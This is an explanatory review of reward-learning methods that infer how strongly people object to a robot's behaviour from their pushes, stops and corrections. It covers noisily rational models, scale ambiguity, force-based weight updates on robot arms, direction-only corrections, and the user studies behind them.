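# Inferring how strongly a person disapproves from the way they intervene

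## What an intervention can reveal beyond refusal

People who work alongside robots and software agents sometimes intervene by stopping them, redirecting them or taking over from them. Researchers in reward learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system infers from people's behaviour what they want it to do, treat these interventions as evidence. The simplest reading is that the person did not want what the system was doing. People also intervene gently or roughly, early or late, once or repeatedly, and some researchers use these differences to estimate how bad the person thought the behaviour was.

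A robot arm is bringing a mug of coffee from a cabinet to a table and carries it too high. One person sitting nearby nudges the arm down, and another shoves it. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the mug as its running example and presents a robot that learns from pushes. Older controllers yield to a push and then return to the planned path. The nudge and the shove are both corrections, meaning interventions that also show or imply what the system should do instead. Someone who hit a stop button would have intervened without correcting anything. Both corrections indicate that the mug should come down. The shove may also mean that the second person disapproves more strongly, but it is difficult to know when a learner is justified in inferring this.

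### Disapproval as a difference in reward

A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour, with higher scores for better behaviour. For robot arms it is usually a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of behaviour such as the height of the mug or its tilt:

reward = theta · Phi(trajectory)

Here a trajectory is a whole path from start to finish, Phi(trajectory) lists the total of each feature along it, and theta lists the weight a person gives each feature. The robot can measure Phi but not theta. Losey and colleagues point out that theta differs between people and can change from one day to the next.

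The strength of a person's disapproval is the reward of the alternative they want minus the reward of what the system is doing. Suppose the robot carries the mug 20 centimetres higher than either person would like, and the path they want is otherwise the same. If the first person's weight on height is −0.05 per centimetre and the second's is −0.1, their strengths of disapproval are 1 and 2.

A robot can infer from a "no" alone that both people prefer the lower path to the higher one. That is enough for many purposes, but not when the robot has to trade one fault against another. Suppose the arm can only reach the lower path by tilting the mug, and both people rate the tilt at −1.5. The robot should leave the mug high for the first person, because going low would gain 1 but lose 1.5, while for the second it should go low and accept the tilt. Both people gave the same "no" and both would prefer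 an upright mug to a tilted one, so the robot can't make the right choice for each of them using only better-or-worse judgments about single faults.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved a general version of this for language models. If the data contain only ordinal judgments (which of two responses is better), no training algorithm can always pick the model that its developer would most prefer. In their illustration, one model removes a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a rival wins on two other prompts with better spelling and style, worth 0.2 each. Counting wins favours the rival by two to one. They therefore asked annotators how much they would pay for each improvement, covering more than 25,000 pairs of responses. A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on order alone.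 The test favours the first model because it uses the kind of data that model learned from, but the result does show that the amounts contain information the order leaves out.

The strength of a preference also matters when outcomes are uncertain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. A slight preference for the good outcome over the mediocre one favours caution, while a strong preference may justify the risk. Preference strengths can also imply an ordering that nobody has stated. Someone who strongly prefers A to C but only weakly prefers A to B must prefer B to C.

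A learner could ask people how strongly they disapprove. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) replaces the choice between two robot trajectories with a slider that shows how strongly a person prefers one of them. But someone pushing a robot away from their coffee can't use a slider at that moment, so the learner has to infer the strength of their disapproval from the push or do without it.

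### Interventions as choices

To infer a reward function from an act, a learner needs an assumption about how people act. The usual one is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose an act with probability proportional to exp(beta × its reward). The rationality coefficient, beta, is how reliably a person's acts follow their reward function. When beta is zero, the person acts at random, and as beta grows, they almost always choose the best option.

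*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) justifies the formula with "satisficing", the idea that people settle for a good enough option. If we know only how far a person falls short of the best reward on average, this exponential distribution is the one that adds no further assumption. A larger shortfall corresponds to a lower beta.

Their larger claim is that many kinds of human feedback fit the same formula once the modeller has specified the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be implicit, and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour. This translation is needed because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a button press. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior belief in each candidate reward function by the probability that a person with that reward function would have made the observed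 choice.

What the learner can get out of an intervention therefore depends on the options that the modeller wrote down. For switching a robot off, which earlier researchers had studied as a one-shot "off-switch game", Jeon and colleagues list two: press the button, or do nothing. Doing nothing stands for the trajectory the robot was going to follow. Pressing stands for what it had done so far, followed by staying still. With two options the noisily rational model reduces to

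P(off) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × difference))

where the difference is the reward of stopping minus the reward of carrying on. Force and speed appear nowhere in this. A person who slaps the button in alarm and one who taps it with a sigh have both chosen "off", and the learner ends up with the same belief about each of them.

A single press carries very little information about how large the objection is. With beta at 1, a person for whom stopping is better by 3 presses with probability 0.95, and one for whom it is better by 10 presses with probability above 0.99. So a press is strong evidence against the person liking the path, but it barely distinguishes a serious objection from a huge one. This is hard to reconcile with a remark in the introduction to the same paper, that a robot switched off in panic should conclude that whatever it was about to do has a "tragically low reward", because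 the panic is not among the options. A press also doesn't measure strength of disapproval as defined above, because it compares the high path with a mug hanging motionless in the air, which neither person at the table wants.

Reward and punishment work the same way, with the person giving either +1 or −1. Earlier experiments had found that people judge a robot against their expectations, so Jeon and colleagues let +1 stand for what the robot did and −1 for what the person had expected it to do. That is closer to the comparison one wants, but the person still has only two options, so a −1 can't show how furious they are.

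With a physical correction, by contrast, the options are all the displacements of the arm that the person could have produced, and the grounding function spreads the chosen displacement smoothly along the rest of the path. A 3-centimetre nudge and a 15-centimetre shove are separate options, each with its own probability, so the size of the push can change what the learner believes.

Even so, displacement mainly shows *where* a person wants the mug. It shows how much they care only if pushing takes effort they would rather avoid. Losey and colleagues subtract a penalty for effort from the reward, equal to a weight lambda times the square of the force. Suppose for simplicity that each newton of push improves the path by w in the person's eyes. A push of u newtons is then worth w × u − lambda × u², which is greatest at u = w / (2 × lambda). A person who pushes twice as hard as another therefore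 cares twice as much, as long as both find pushing equally tiresome. If the second person's lambda is half the first's, they will push twice as hard while caring the same amount.

A learner can infer more from an intervention if it considers more of the options the person had. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, treat an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot. This lets the learner use the timing of the stop, though still not its force. Jeon and colleagues add the choice between kinds of intervention. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the person could either correct the robot's path or switch it off. When every available correction led through lava, a learner that considered why the person had switched the robot off instead of correcting it became surer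 that lava was bad than a learner that considered only the "off". The gain depends on people weighing the alternatives. When the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a learner that assumed otherwise did worse, and Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the assumption in that case.

### The scale problem

Suppose that each of the two people pushes the arm down on 88 of every 100 high passes. The learner treats each pass as a choice between the robot's path and the lower one, so the chance of preferring the alternative is again 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × difference)). This gives 0.88 both when beta is 1 and the difference is 2, and when beta is 2 and the difference is 1. The first case describes someone who minds twice as much as the person in the second but acts less consistently. Only the product of beta and the difference enters the formula, so watching another thousand passes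 would not help the learner tell the two people apart.

The same difficulty arises in newer settings. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes it for competing agents as "multiplicative scale ambiguity". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a numerical example in which doubling a labeller's noise lowers their accuracy from 90% to 75% on the same pairs, exactly as halving every difference in reward would.

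A modeller can remove the ambiguity by fixing the scale of the weights. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) requires the reward weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so choices that vary enough determine both the weights and the noise. These weights can show whether a person cares more about height than about tilt, but not whether one person cares more than another about everything, because everyone's weights have the same total.

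Comparisons within one person also need beta to stay put from one choice to the next, and there is good reason to doubt that it does. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give every judgment its own beta, which they lower when a language model rates the judgment as probably the product of a cognitive bias. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, lets beta stand for attention and adds a term for default habits, so that the log-odds of a choice are

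default + beta × difference

and then shows that one can pick almost any rewards at all and find defaults that make them fit the observed choices perfectly. Xing separates comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The mug has both. A person who lets a high pass go by may not mind, or may have been looking at their phone.

Errors of this kind can affect the order of the estimated values as well as their sizes. In one of Xing's examples, three items are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a majority prefers the better item in every pair. But people attend five times as closely when comparing the lower two as when comparing the upper two, so a standard model fitted to their choices ranks the middle item first.

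To determine beta itself, the learner needs some case in which it already knows the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states this requirement, and *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) meets a similar one with two anchor labels attached to individual responses. Ghosal and colleagues asked people to give feedback as if they held a reward function chosen by the experimenters, then fitted beta separately for each kind of feedback. In a study with seven users, this improved learning from demonstrations, which were hard to give through an awkward interface, but made little difference for comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. The sample was small, and Ghosal and colleagues concede that one cannot always "incept" a reward function into someone's head.

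They also found that overestimating beta is worse than underestimating it, because an underestimate only makes the learner slow to commit, while an overestimate makes it mistake slips for considered judgments. If a person makes a choice that is worse than their best option by 1 under their own reward function, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most 0.37 when the learner assumes a beta of 1, and at most 0.007 when it assumes 5. At a beta of 5, one clumsy shove could nearly rule out the true reward function.

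### What else makes a push hard

Force, speed and timing provide information beyond whether a person intervened, so they might help distinguish a strong objection from a reliable one. But they don't depend on disapproval alone. A hard shove can result from strong disapproval, but also from certainty, urgency, the force physically required, or the person's state and habits.

There is fairly good evidence that the force people use reflects how they value their options. In *Motor response vigour and visual fixation patterns reflect subjective valuation* (Smith and Peters, 2022), 40 people squeezed a hand grip to choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. A light squeeze was enough, and the experimenters had told them that force was irrelevant, but they still squeezed harder and answered faster when one option was worth much more to them than the other. A robot would need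 this pattern to infer strength of disapproval from the force of a push. However, in an exploratory analysis, force followed the *total* value of the two options even more closely than the difference between them. The experiment did not test pushes on robots, but if they work the same way, the force of a push may partly reflect how much is at stake overall, whereas strength of disapproval is only the difference between the options.

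Certainty is harder to separate out, because people tend to be surest when the gap is wide. Still, the second person at the table may mind the high mug only slightly and be entirely sure about it. *The relationship between response dynamics and the formation of confidence* reports that slower decisions go with lower confidence across many studies. It also raises the possibility that people judge how sure they are partly from how their own movement felt. *Reduced choice-confidence in negative numerals* uses the pressure on a button as a hidden measure of confidence while people pick the larger of two numbers, a task that doesn't involve disapproval.

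Urgency makes an intervention more forceful regardless of how strongly the person disapproves. Moving an arm from rest over the same distance in half the time takes about four times the force, so a person who notices the mug just before it hits a lampshade has to shove. *The effect of the preferred hand on drawing movement* lists time limits and posture among the external conditions that set the speed of arm movements, along with internal ones such as emotion and intention.

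The force a person applies also depends on the robot's stiffness. Many arms use impedance control, which makes the arm act like a spring that yields to a push and pulls back towards its planned path. Holding the arm 10 centimetres below that path takes 10 newtons if the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, and 30 newtons if it is 300. A learner that compared raw forces across those two settings would infer three times as much disapproval from the same correction on the stiffer robot.

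How forcefully someone intervenes may also depend on how briskly they usually move. In *How individual vigor shapes human–human physical interaction*, Verdel, Berret and Burdet (2026) measured how fast 20 people made wrist movements at their own pace, both freely and against two levels of resistance. Differences between individuals accounted for 81.2% of the variance in their speed scores. Moving the wrist towards a target on a screen is very different from shoving a robot, but if the trait carries over, it could explain much of the difference between the nudge and the shove. Temporary states matter too, and in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) propose that a learner record what the person knew and how tired they were along with the feedback itself. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend comparing such signals only within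 one person or one similar context. This helps account for differences in briskness, but not for a person being more certain or more hurried on one occasion than on the next.

### Preference and confidence

Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) met a version of this problem years earlier in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, when they were building a recommender for television programmes from viewing records alone. Such records are implicit feedback, information in behaviour that the person did not produce in order to teach. They argued that repeated viewing gives more confidence that a person likes a programme, but does not show how much they like it. Someone may watch their favourite film only once, and watch a series they merely quite like every week. Repetition adds confidence because a single viewing might be an accident, or a television left on in front of someone asleep,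 while a habit probably is not.

So they split each record into a preference and a confidence. The preference is 1 if the person watched the programme at all and 0 if not. The confidence is 1 + alpha × the amount watched, and alpha = 40 worked well in their data. A programme never watched gets a confidence of 1, and one watched twice gets 81. The system fits its predictions to the preferences and weights each squared error by the confidence, so errors on habitual programmes count more than errors on the rest.

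For the mug, the same split separates how much the person minds from how sure the robot can be that they mind. The noisily rational model represents the first as the difference in reward and the second as beta, but it multiplies them together, so choices alone cannot distinguish them. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the recorded preference only two values and treating every difference of degree as a difference in confidence. A robot that handled pushes this way would treat a shove as better evidence than a nudge that the mug is too high, but not as a sign that the height matters more.

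## How a push on a robot changes its goals

The best-known method for learning from pushes treats a shove as a sign that the height matters more. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017), a robot arm changes the weights in its reward function while someone is pushing it, and a harder push changes them more. Losey and colleagues later expanded this work into the journal article that the mug example comes from.

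### Springing back to the old path

Under impedance control, the usual way of making an arm safe to touch, the motors combine the pull of a spring with some damping:

motor torque = stiffness × (planned position − actual position) + damping × (planned speed − actual speed)

The robot's plan never changes, so the mug rises again as soon as the person lets go, and they have to hold it down all the way to the table.

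Losey and O'Malley (2017), in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, let a push bend the next second or so of the robot's plan. Ten people wore a robotic wrist device that moved a cursor round a circle, and had to steer it past two obstacles. Under impedance control alone, they applied 4.64 newton-metres of torque on average and pushed for 57.9% of each lap. When their pushes also bent the plan, these figures fell to 2.25 newton-metres and 20.8%, with no significant change in accuracy. The robot ignored forces below a minimum so that an accidental touch would not bend the path, so a very gentle objection would not have registered either. It also learned nothing about the obstacles, so the plan returned to the original circle after each bend and people had to push again on the next lap.

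### From a push to a new weight

Bajcsy and colleagues use the same kind of bend, but only as a step towards new weights. Their robot goes through the following cycle at every moment someone is pushing it.

First it senses u_H, the torque that the person adds at its joints. In principle it could ask directly how probable that torque would be under each candidate reward function. To do so it would have to work out how well the rest of the task could go after every possible push, which takes far too long for an arm that has to respond at once. So it turns the push into a path:

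xi_H = xi_R + mu × A⁻¹ × U_H

Here xi_R is the path the robot had planned, as a list of positions, and xi_H is the path the robot infers the person wants. U_H contains the person's torque at the current moment and zero at every other moment. The matrix A links each position to its neighbours, so multiplying by its inverse spreads the push smoothly along the path. Without this step, only one point on the path would move. The designer chooses mu, which determines how far a given push bends the path.

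Next comes the model of the person. It is the noisily rational model with beta set to 1 and a penalty for effort:

P(xi_H given xi_R and theta) ∝ exp(theta · Phi(xi_H) − lambda × ‖u_H‖²)

A harder push bends the robot's path further, so Bajcsy and colleagues replace the squared torque with ‖xi_H − xi_R‖², the squared distance between the bent path and the original one.

To get an actual probability, the robot would have to divide this by its total over all the paths the person could have asked for. That total is also too slow to compute, so they approximate it by looking only at the neighbourhood of the robot's own path. This leaves

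exp(theta · (Phi(xi_H) − Phi(xi_R)) − lambda × ‖xi_H − xi_R‖²)

The robot then looks for the single most probable theta, starting from a prior belief in the shape of a bell curve with variance alpha around its initial weights. The effort penalty has the same value whichever theta the robot considers, so it makes no difference to which one is most probable. It drops out, and the update is

theta' = theta + alpha × (Phi(xi_H) − Phi(xi_R))

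If the bent path is lower than the planned one, the weight on height goes down. The robot then plans the best path under the new weights, and the impedance controller follows that path instead. When the person lets go, the mug stays low. The new weights apply to the rest of the task, so a robot that someone has pushed away from one obstacle will keep further from the next one too.

Losey and colleagues have the robot replan from the start of the task, rather than from wherever the person has moved the arm, because otherwise the arm would stop resisting. People use that resistance to feel where the robot now plans to go, and so whether they need to keep pushing.

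### What the size of the push changes

Force affects this calculation only through the bend in the path, which is proportional to the torque. If a feature changes in proportion to the bend, the change in its weight is also proportional to the torque.

Suppose alpha is 5 and a push of 2 newtons lowers the mug's height, summed along the path, by 0.1 metres. The weight on height then changes by 5 × (−0.1) = −0.5. A push of 6 newtons lowers the summed height by 0.3 metres, so the weight changes by −1.5. If the weight started at zero, the robot will give up three times as much of anything else it values to lower the mug by a given amount after the harder push as it would after the softer one.

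The robot repeats the update for as long as the person pushes, so a long, gentle push can change the weight as much as a short, hard one. For example, three steps at 2 newtons move the weight about as far as one step at 6, if the planned path has changed little in the meantime.

The designer picks mu and alpha, and doubling either one doubles the change in the weight, so the resulting weight doesn't measure how much the person minds. In practice, the weight stays limited because people stop pushing once the path suits them. If the person who nudges and the person who shoves both let go when the mug reaches the same height, the robot should end up with similar weights for both, though it will reach them faster with the shove.

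The weight at which someone lets go contains some information about how strongly they disapprove. In the experiments, the robot's weight on path length was fixed, so a person who kept pushing until the robot accepted a long detour showed that they would accept a much longer path to keep the mug low. But this information comes from where the person stopped, not from how hard they pushed. Force has more influence on the final weight when the push is a single quick shove that ends before the robot has time to respond.

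### What effort could reveal

The effort penalty drops out only because of the approximation to the total. To see this, take a simple push that is worth g to the person for every newton they apply, where g depends on theta. The probability of a push of u newtons is then proportional to exp(g × u − lambda × u²). Adding this up exactly over all possible pushes gives a total proportional to

exp(g² / (4 × lambda))

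which does depend on theta. If the robot divides by this total, the person's pushes follow a bell curve centred on the best trade-off between benefit and effort, u = g / (2 × lambda). The robot can turn this round and estimate g as 2 × lambda × u.

Keeping the total would let the robot treat a soft push as evidence against a large weight, since someone who minded that much would have pushed harder. The published update instead makes the weight on height more negative after any downward push, however soft. Suppose again that each newton lowers the summed height by 0.05 metres, and let lambda be 0.01. Someone whose weight on height is −2.4 gains 0.12 per newton and should push with 6 newtons, while someone whose weight is −0.8 should push with 2. If a robot's current estimate is −2.4 and it feels a push of 2 newtons, the published update moves the estimate to −2.9, while the exact calculation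 would move it back towards −0.8.

The published update has some merit here, because by the time its estimate reaches −2.4, the robot is probably already carrying the mug lower, and a further small push may well mean "slightly lower still". An exact calculation would have to account for how much there was still to gain at the new height.

Even an exact calculation would give only the ratio of g to lambda, so someone who finds pushing easier would still seem to mind more. Watching many pushes helps a little. The robot can learn g / lambda from the average force and beta × lambda from the variance, which is 1 / (2 × beta × lambda) for a general beta. But these two measurements can't determine all three unknowns. Somebody with twice the g, twice the lambda and half the beta would push in exactly the same way, so this is the scale problem again. To fix the scale, the robot would need to know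 how hard this person finds pushing, for example from pushes whose value to them it already knew.

The assumption that every newton is worth the same is also unrealistic, since nobody wants the mug pushed through the table. Suppose instead that the person wants the arm D metres lower, that being away from that position costs them w times the squared distance, and that the arm resists like a spring of stiffness K. The push that balances the remaining error against the effort is

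u = K × D × r / (1 + r), where r = w / (lambda × K²)

If the arm's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre and the target is 10 centimetres down, holding the arm at the target takes 10 newtons. A person for whom r is 1 pushes with 5 newtons, and would push with 6.7 if they minded twice as much. At an r of 10, minding twice as much raises the force only from 9.1 newtons to 9.5. The strength of disapproval, w × D², doubles in both cases. People who mind a great deal already push the arm nearly where they want it, so minding more adds little force. Force can therefore show how strongly people disapprove mainly when they stop short of what they want because pushing is a nuisance.

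In *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, Losey and O'Malley (2019) assume that people push in proportion to the gap between the robot's path and the one they want, in position and in speed. On that assumption, a push of 6 newtons rather than 2 means that the mug is three times as far from the right place, but it doesn't indicate how much the person minds. The assumption also lets the robot correct its path directly instead of replanning it from a reward function. Losey and O'Malley consider such replanning practical only for simple tasks with a few features.

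### Testing the method on people

Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten people with technical backgrounds from the University of California, Berkeley. Each participant used two versions of a seven-jointed robot arm, one that learned from pushes and one under plain impedance control, in an order that varied between participants. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup and made one mistake: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or passed it over a laptop. Each movement took 15 seconds, and participants tried every task twice with each version. The experimenters chose the right path, showed it to the participants, and asked them to get the robot to follow it with as little pushing as possible.

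In all three tasks, people pushed with less total effort and for less time when the robot learned (p < 0.0001 in each). Across the tasks, the differences were large for both effort (F(1,116) = 86.29) and time (F(1,116) = 75.52), and the cup's path was also closer to the right one. On a seven-point scale for understanding what they wanted, participants gave the learning robot 5.1 and the other robot 1.7. They did not find the learning robot any more predictable. One said that if they pushed hard enough, it would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly.

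This is good evidence that a robot should learn from pushes instead of springing back, but not that the force of a push measures disapproval, because the experimenters gave everyone the same goal and did not vary how much it mattered. They also did not test a robot that learned from the direction of a push and ignored its force, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from using the force.

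The simulations in the journal version suggest that the method does not depend on people weighing benefit against effort. In the main comparison, the simulated person guided the arm back to the right path whenever it strayed too far, and the learning robot still did much better than impedance control. Losey and colleagues also simulated a person who did follow the noisily rational model, which let them check how much the approximations worsened performance. Regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible path, was 0.62 on a normalised scale for their method and 0.55 for a slower one that tracked a whole distribution over theta. In another comparison, the learning robot kept away from a laptop unaided after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

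### One feature at a time

Pushing a mug down usually tilts it a little. The basic update doesn't distinguish accidental changes from intended ones, so the robot also wrongly learns that the person likes a tilted mug. If the tilt grows in proportion to the force, pushing three times as hard makes this false preference three times as strong.

Losey and colleagues avoid this by assuming that people want to change only one feature at any moment. The robot puts all features on a common scale, finds the one that the push changed most, and updates only that feature's weight. If a push changes height by −0.10 and tilt by 0.04, and alpha is 5, the weight on height changes by −0.5 and the weight on tilt stays the same instead of rising by 0.2. The size of the push still determines how much the updated weight changes.

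In a simulation with a clumsy person, who tended to pull the cup towards themselves while lowering it, learning only about the feature that a push changed most cut the average number of time steps that needed a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. In a study with twelve people, this rule gave the robot better weights when both the height and the tilt of the cup were wrong at the start. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the tilt, which was already right, but the robot learned the height less accurately, probably because it learned nothing about height from a push whose largest change was an accidental tilt. People made fewer corrections that moved the robot's weights in the opposite direction to what they meant, but they did not push significantly less hard or for less time.

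Both updates also treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and has the robot interpret connected corrections together.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

With a fixed alpha, the fiftieth push can move the weights as far as the first, and the robot has no record of which weights it is unsure about. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replace alpha with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements:

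theta' = theta + gain × (Phi(xi_H) − Phi(xi_R))

The gain is high when the robot's estimate of a weight is uncertain and low when corrections are noisy. In the simplest case, there is one weight that does not drift, the initial variance of the robot's estimate equals the noise variance, and changing the weight by one unit changes the feature by one unit. The gain is then 1/2 for the first correction, 1/3 for the second and 1/4 for the third. With several features the gain is a matrix, so the robot can adjust its weight for the table quickly while barely changing its weight for the laptop.

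The size of the correction affects the new estimate but not the new uncertainty. In the filter's equations, the uncertainty after a correction depends on the uncertainty before it, the expected noise, and how much the features of the best path would change if the weights changed. A nudge and a shove in the same situation therefore leave the robot equally uncertain, and the shove does not count as better evidence. Losey and O'Malley use this property to let the robot compute, before anyone touches it, which starting position or laptop placement would make the next correction most informative.

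Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only on simulated people, in 48 arrangements of laptop, table and starting position. It learned the weights faster than the basic update did, even though they set alpha at each step to the filter's average gain and the simulated corrections were biased in a way the filter's assumptions ruled out. Bajcsy and colleagues require only that the corrected path be better than the planned one, whereas the filter treats the corrected path as a noisy version of the person's best path. Under the filter, a large correction therefore means that the person's preferred path has very different features from the robot's.

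### Measured force in newer systems

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 measure the force of corrections more carefully, but they mostly use it to decide how the robot should move. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Song, Liang and Zheng (2025) aim to let people redirect a robot arm with a brief touch instead of guiding it by hand. At each joint, their robot subtracts the torque its own motion should require from the torque it measures, and attributes the remainder to the person. A push adds torque at the joints between the robot's base and the point of contact but hardly affects those beyond it, so the pattern shows which segment the person touched. The robot then searches along that segment for the place and force that best explain the remainder. It caps the force at a preset maximum, so it treats all harder pushes as equally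 strong.

Song and colleagues say that the size and direction of a contact force "inherently encode" the change in motion a person wants. The survey *Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (2025) agrees that contact forces give the clearest view of a partner's short-term intentions, but warns that those intentions are hard to separate from disturbances in the environment.

Force can also be part of what the person is teaching. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) mount a handle on a robot's arm so that people can push it while the robot's existing controller keeps running. Each newton moves the arm about a millimetre off course. The robot learned a small additional controller from 50 episodes of these corrections, which let it make the adjustments itself. Its success rate rose from 40% to 100% at flipping books upright on a shelf, and from 20% to 70%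 at fitting a belt over two pulleys. The best version without force readings did 45 and 20 percentage points worse on these tasks, respectively. But a large force here shows how firmly the robot should press, for example when holding a book against the shelf, so a person may push harder because the book is heavy rather than because they disapprove more strongly.

*FAWAM* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which a person takes over through a second arm that lets them feel the contact, and the robot learns the difference between the person's command and its own. In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), the size of people's corrections determines only how widely the robot experiments. The robot then adopts the correction that earns the most reward in the task, even if it differs from what the person did.

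None of these systems turns force into a difference in reward. Some researchers who do learn rewards from corrections have stopped using how hard the person pushed and use where they moved the robot instead. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, train a neural network to score the corrected path above similar alternatives, so a designer doesn't have to list the features in advance. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, convert 876 corrections by 120 people into pairs of better and worse behaviour.

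## Methods that ignore or discount the size of a correction

Someone who wants a robot to carry a mug two centimetres lower can easily push it down by six. A robot that changes its weights in proportion to the push may carry the mug too low, and the person has to push it back up. Some researchers avoid this by having the robot ignore the size of a push. Others have the robot judge whether a push makes sense as an attempt to change something it knows about, and learn less from the push if it doesn't.

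### Keeping only the direction

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, assume only that a correction points towards improvement. If the robot changed its motor commands by a tiny amount in the direction of the push, the person's reward should go up. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, this gives an inequality that the person's weights must satisfy:

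theta · h + b > 0

Here h lists how fast each feature changes in the direction of the push, and b is how fast a fixed reward for reaching the target changes. The robot can calculate both from its own plan. Doubling the force of a push doubles both h and b, so it rules out the same weights.

Each set of weights is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The inequality cuts this space in two, and the robot discards the side where the push would be a mistake. The cut always passes through the robot's current guess, because no tiny change could improve the robot's plan under that guess. The robot therefore uses a cutting-plane method, which places the next guess near the middle of the remaining region, at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside, so that any cut will remove a good share. With r weights to learn, each correction leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the remaining volume.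 For five weights, ten corrections leave at most 11% of the original volume.

In a version with one unknown weight, theta, the mug travels at height h, in centimetres, and the reward is theta × h − (h − 40)² / 20. The second term is a known penalty for leaving the height of the cabinet. The best height is then 40 + 10 × theta. If theta could be anything from −4 to 0, the robot starts by guessing −2 and carries the mug at 20 centimetres. From a downward push, it infers that theta is below −2, so it guesses −3 and carries the mug at 10. If the person now pushes up, theta must lie between −3 and −2. The robot learns how much the person cares about height, relative to the known penalty, from the height at which their pushes change direction, without needing to know how hard they pushed.

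But in this example, even the slightest downward nudge lowers the mug by 10 centimetres. The distance depends on the robot's uncertainty rather than on what the person did, so the robot can overshoot on its own. This seems to happen in practice. In one round of a flying game that Jin and colleagues describe in detail, the participant pressed "up" twice during the first flight and "down" during the second.

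The method is also more vulnerable to mistakes than a gradual update, because one push in the wrong direction can permanently rule out the true weights. Jin and colleagues address this by letting the robot average several corrections before it makes a cut, so that only the average has to point in the right direction. With real pushes, the robot would have to scale them to the same size first, or one hard push in the wrong direction could outweigh several gentle ones in the right direction.

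A person can give a directional correction without a push. *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* (2025) describes someone who inspects a planned motion and marks a moment when it should have accelerated more, without saying by how much.

### Why large corrections overshoot

An over-correction pushes the robot so far past the desired motion that the result is worse than before. Methods that use the size of a push usually assume that the path the robot infers from the push is better than the one it had planned. Suppose the mug is 10 centimetres too high and the person dislikes errors in either direction equally. Any downward shift of less than 20 centimetres is an improvement. If the mug is only 1 centimetre too high, the shift has to be less than 2 centimetres. The range of acceptable sizes shrinks as the robot gets closer to what the person wants,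 but half of all possible directions are always acceptable.

Jin and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated pendulum that had to swing upright. They compared their directional method with an older one, which adds a multiple of the change in features to the weights, using simulated corrections of three sizes. The older method learned quickly with the largest size, 0.00125, but its errors rose sharply after about 30 corrections. It was stable but slow with the smallest, 0.0008. At the two larger sizes it also settled on the wrong weights, although these could produce the right motion. The directional method found the true weights at all three sizes, with fewer corrections.

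The simulated person always pushed in the right direction, with the same force no matter how little was left to correct. Real people can ease off as the robot gets closer, so the simulation probably exaggerates how often they would overshoot. Still, the simulation shows that the older method is sensitive to a modest change in the size of corrections.

### Teaching with a keyboard

Jin and colleagues then had 17 volunteers from Purdue University's engineering college teach simulated robots in two games. In one, a robot arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) had to fly through a gate and land. The robots had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Each volunteer played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which method they were using. A round failed if it took more than 20 corrections in the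 arm game or 15 in the quadrotor game.

| | Arm game | Quadrotor game |
|---|---|---|
| Success, direction only | 97.65% | 94% |
| Success, direction and size | 80.00% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round, direction only | 3.66 | 3.27 |
| Corrections per successful round, direction and size | 11.21 | 12.20 |

All four differences were statistically significant, though the two in success rate were only modestly so (p = 0.031 and 0.032). In the arm game, the older method's success rate also varied much more between people, with a standard deviation of 31.62 percentage points against 6.64 for the directional method. Participants failed an average of 0.82 early rounds of that game before they learned to use the older method, and none with the directional one. Ten of the 17 said that the robot seemed much smarter when it used only the direction of their corrections. In a later test, a novice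 used three corrections to teach a real quadrotor to fly through a gate.

Participants gave all these corrections with a keyboard. The older method measured the size of a correction by how long they held down a key, up to a maximum. Someone holding a key feels no resistance and their effort hardly changes, unlike someone pushing a robot's arm. The study therefore shows that the length of a key press was a poor guide to how far the robot should change, but it provides little evidence about force.

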